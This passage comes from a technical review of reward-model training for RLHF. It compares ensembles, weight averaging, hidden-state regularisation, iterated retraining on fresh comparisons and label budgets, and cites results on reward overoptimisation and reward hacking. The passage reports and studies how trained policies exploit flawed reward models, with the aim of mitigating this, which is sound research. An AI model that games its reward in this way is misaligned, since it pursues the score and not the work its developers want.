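The mean rates the two answers equally, so the single faulty score still does damage. Both of the cautious rules put A well ahead.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of the overoptimisation study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In half of the setups, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The members of each ensemble had the same training data and differed only in the order of the pairs and the initial weights of the last layer.

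For best-of-N with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In PPO with noisy labels, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with a KL weight of only 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

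Every reward model in these experiments was trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, well into the range where others had reported harm. An ensemble can evidently make such reward models usable, even with a quarter of the labels reversed. But Coste and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs, so single reward models trained for one epoch might have had less need of an ensemble.

Penalising disagreement between ensemble members helps only with errors that differ between them. All members train on the same labels, so a bias in those labels, or a wrong label that every member has memorised over repeated passes, leads them to agree on the wrong score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites earlier findings that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed to score each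 answer.

### Averaging weights and regularising the model

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) compared ways of training a reward model for images and video, and used each to select outputs. Averaging checkpoints from one run, combining their votes, and training with augmented data generally did better than using a single checkpoint after a fixed number of steps. A developer could combine checkpoints from successive epochs in much the same way.

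Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found less benefit from combining reward models. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model in each of four rounds, and neither averaging the models' weights nor averaging their scores clearly beat using the latest model alone. Ensembles did much better with 160-million-parameter models. The Cohere team averaged language models trained with different seeds and saw a slight gain after imitation training but none after preference tuning.

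Regularisation restricts what the reward model can learn from each pair. One recent technique, hidden-state regularisation, continues to train the model on text generation while it learns to score, so that its internal representations stay useful for more than the preference labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses this technique for its reward model. The technique does not guarantee robustness. The GRM family of reward models was trained this way, and in *HARVE*'s tests one of them scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs on an attack called hedge stripping. However, *HARVE* did not test the same model without regularisation, which might have done even worse.

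Averaging or regularisation could plausibly make a second pass safer, but these experiments don't establish this because none compared regularised and ordinary reward models after one, two and three epochs.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

More passes over old pairs can't teach a reward model about answers unlike any in its training data, and PPO tends to produce such answers. Collecting comparisons between the new policy's answers addresses this directly. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled them, and the team trained a new reward model and then used PPO to train a new policy.

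Using all the labelled pairs collected so far worked better than using only the newest 1,000 or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the gold score of the first round's policy collapsed below zero, while the fourth round's policy kept a positive score under all three methods. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

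The reward models trained for five epochs in every round, so the study tests the effect of fresh data, not of fewer passes. The methods also differed in the amount of training. In the fourth round, five epochs over all 4,000 pairs take four times as many updates as five epochs over the newest 1,000. The extra updates could explain some of the advantage of using all pairs, and training for twenty epochs on the newest pairs would have tested this.

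Wolf and colleagues also found that starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had overoptimised badly often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

A developer also needs a rule for when to end the rounds. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which alternately updates the policy and the reward model, bases this decision on the new policy's win rate on a validation set. With the win-rate threshold at 60%, training stopped in the fourth round and the team kept the policy from the third.

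### A second pass or more labels

New comparisons cost money, while a second pass over existing ones takes only computing time. Stiennon and colleagues provide the best guide to how much new labels help. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels, which is three doublings, therefore added a little over 3 points.

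In the experiments of Verhoeven and colleagues, reward models trained on human labels lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy between the first epoch and the third. If the same scaling applied there, making up the loss would take between three and seven times as many labels. The clearest gains from a second pass were about 3 points, in the RewardBench 2 sweep of Malik and colleagues. Those gains would match the effect of a similar increase in labels, but they came from GPT-4o's labels and a different kind of test.

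The 1.1-point figure may overstate the value of new labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained for one epoch, so doubling the data also doubled the number of updates. Two epochs on 32,000 comparisons would have taken as many updates as one epoch on 64,000, so testing one against the other would show how much of the gain came from new labels and how much from longer training. The published scaling results don't include this test.

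Developers can also use new labels to relabel existing pairs. With a budget of 64,000 labels, a developer could label 64,000 pairs once or about 21,000 pairs three times. Based on the scaling figure, using fewer pairs would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, but the majority labels would be more reliable, and split votes would provide soft labels that reflect actual disagreement. A two-to-one vote gives a label of 0.67, for which the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.69, so further passes over that pair would not push its margin past that point.
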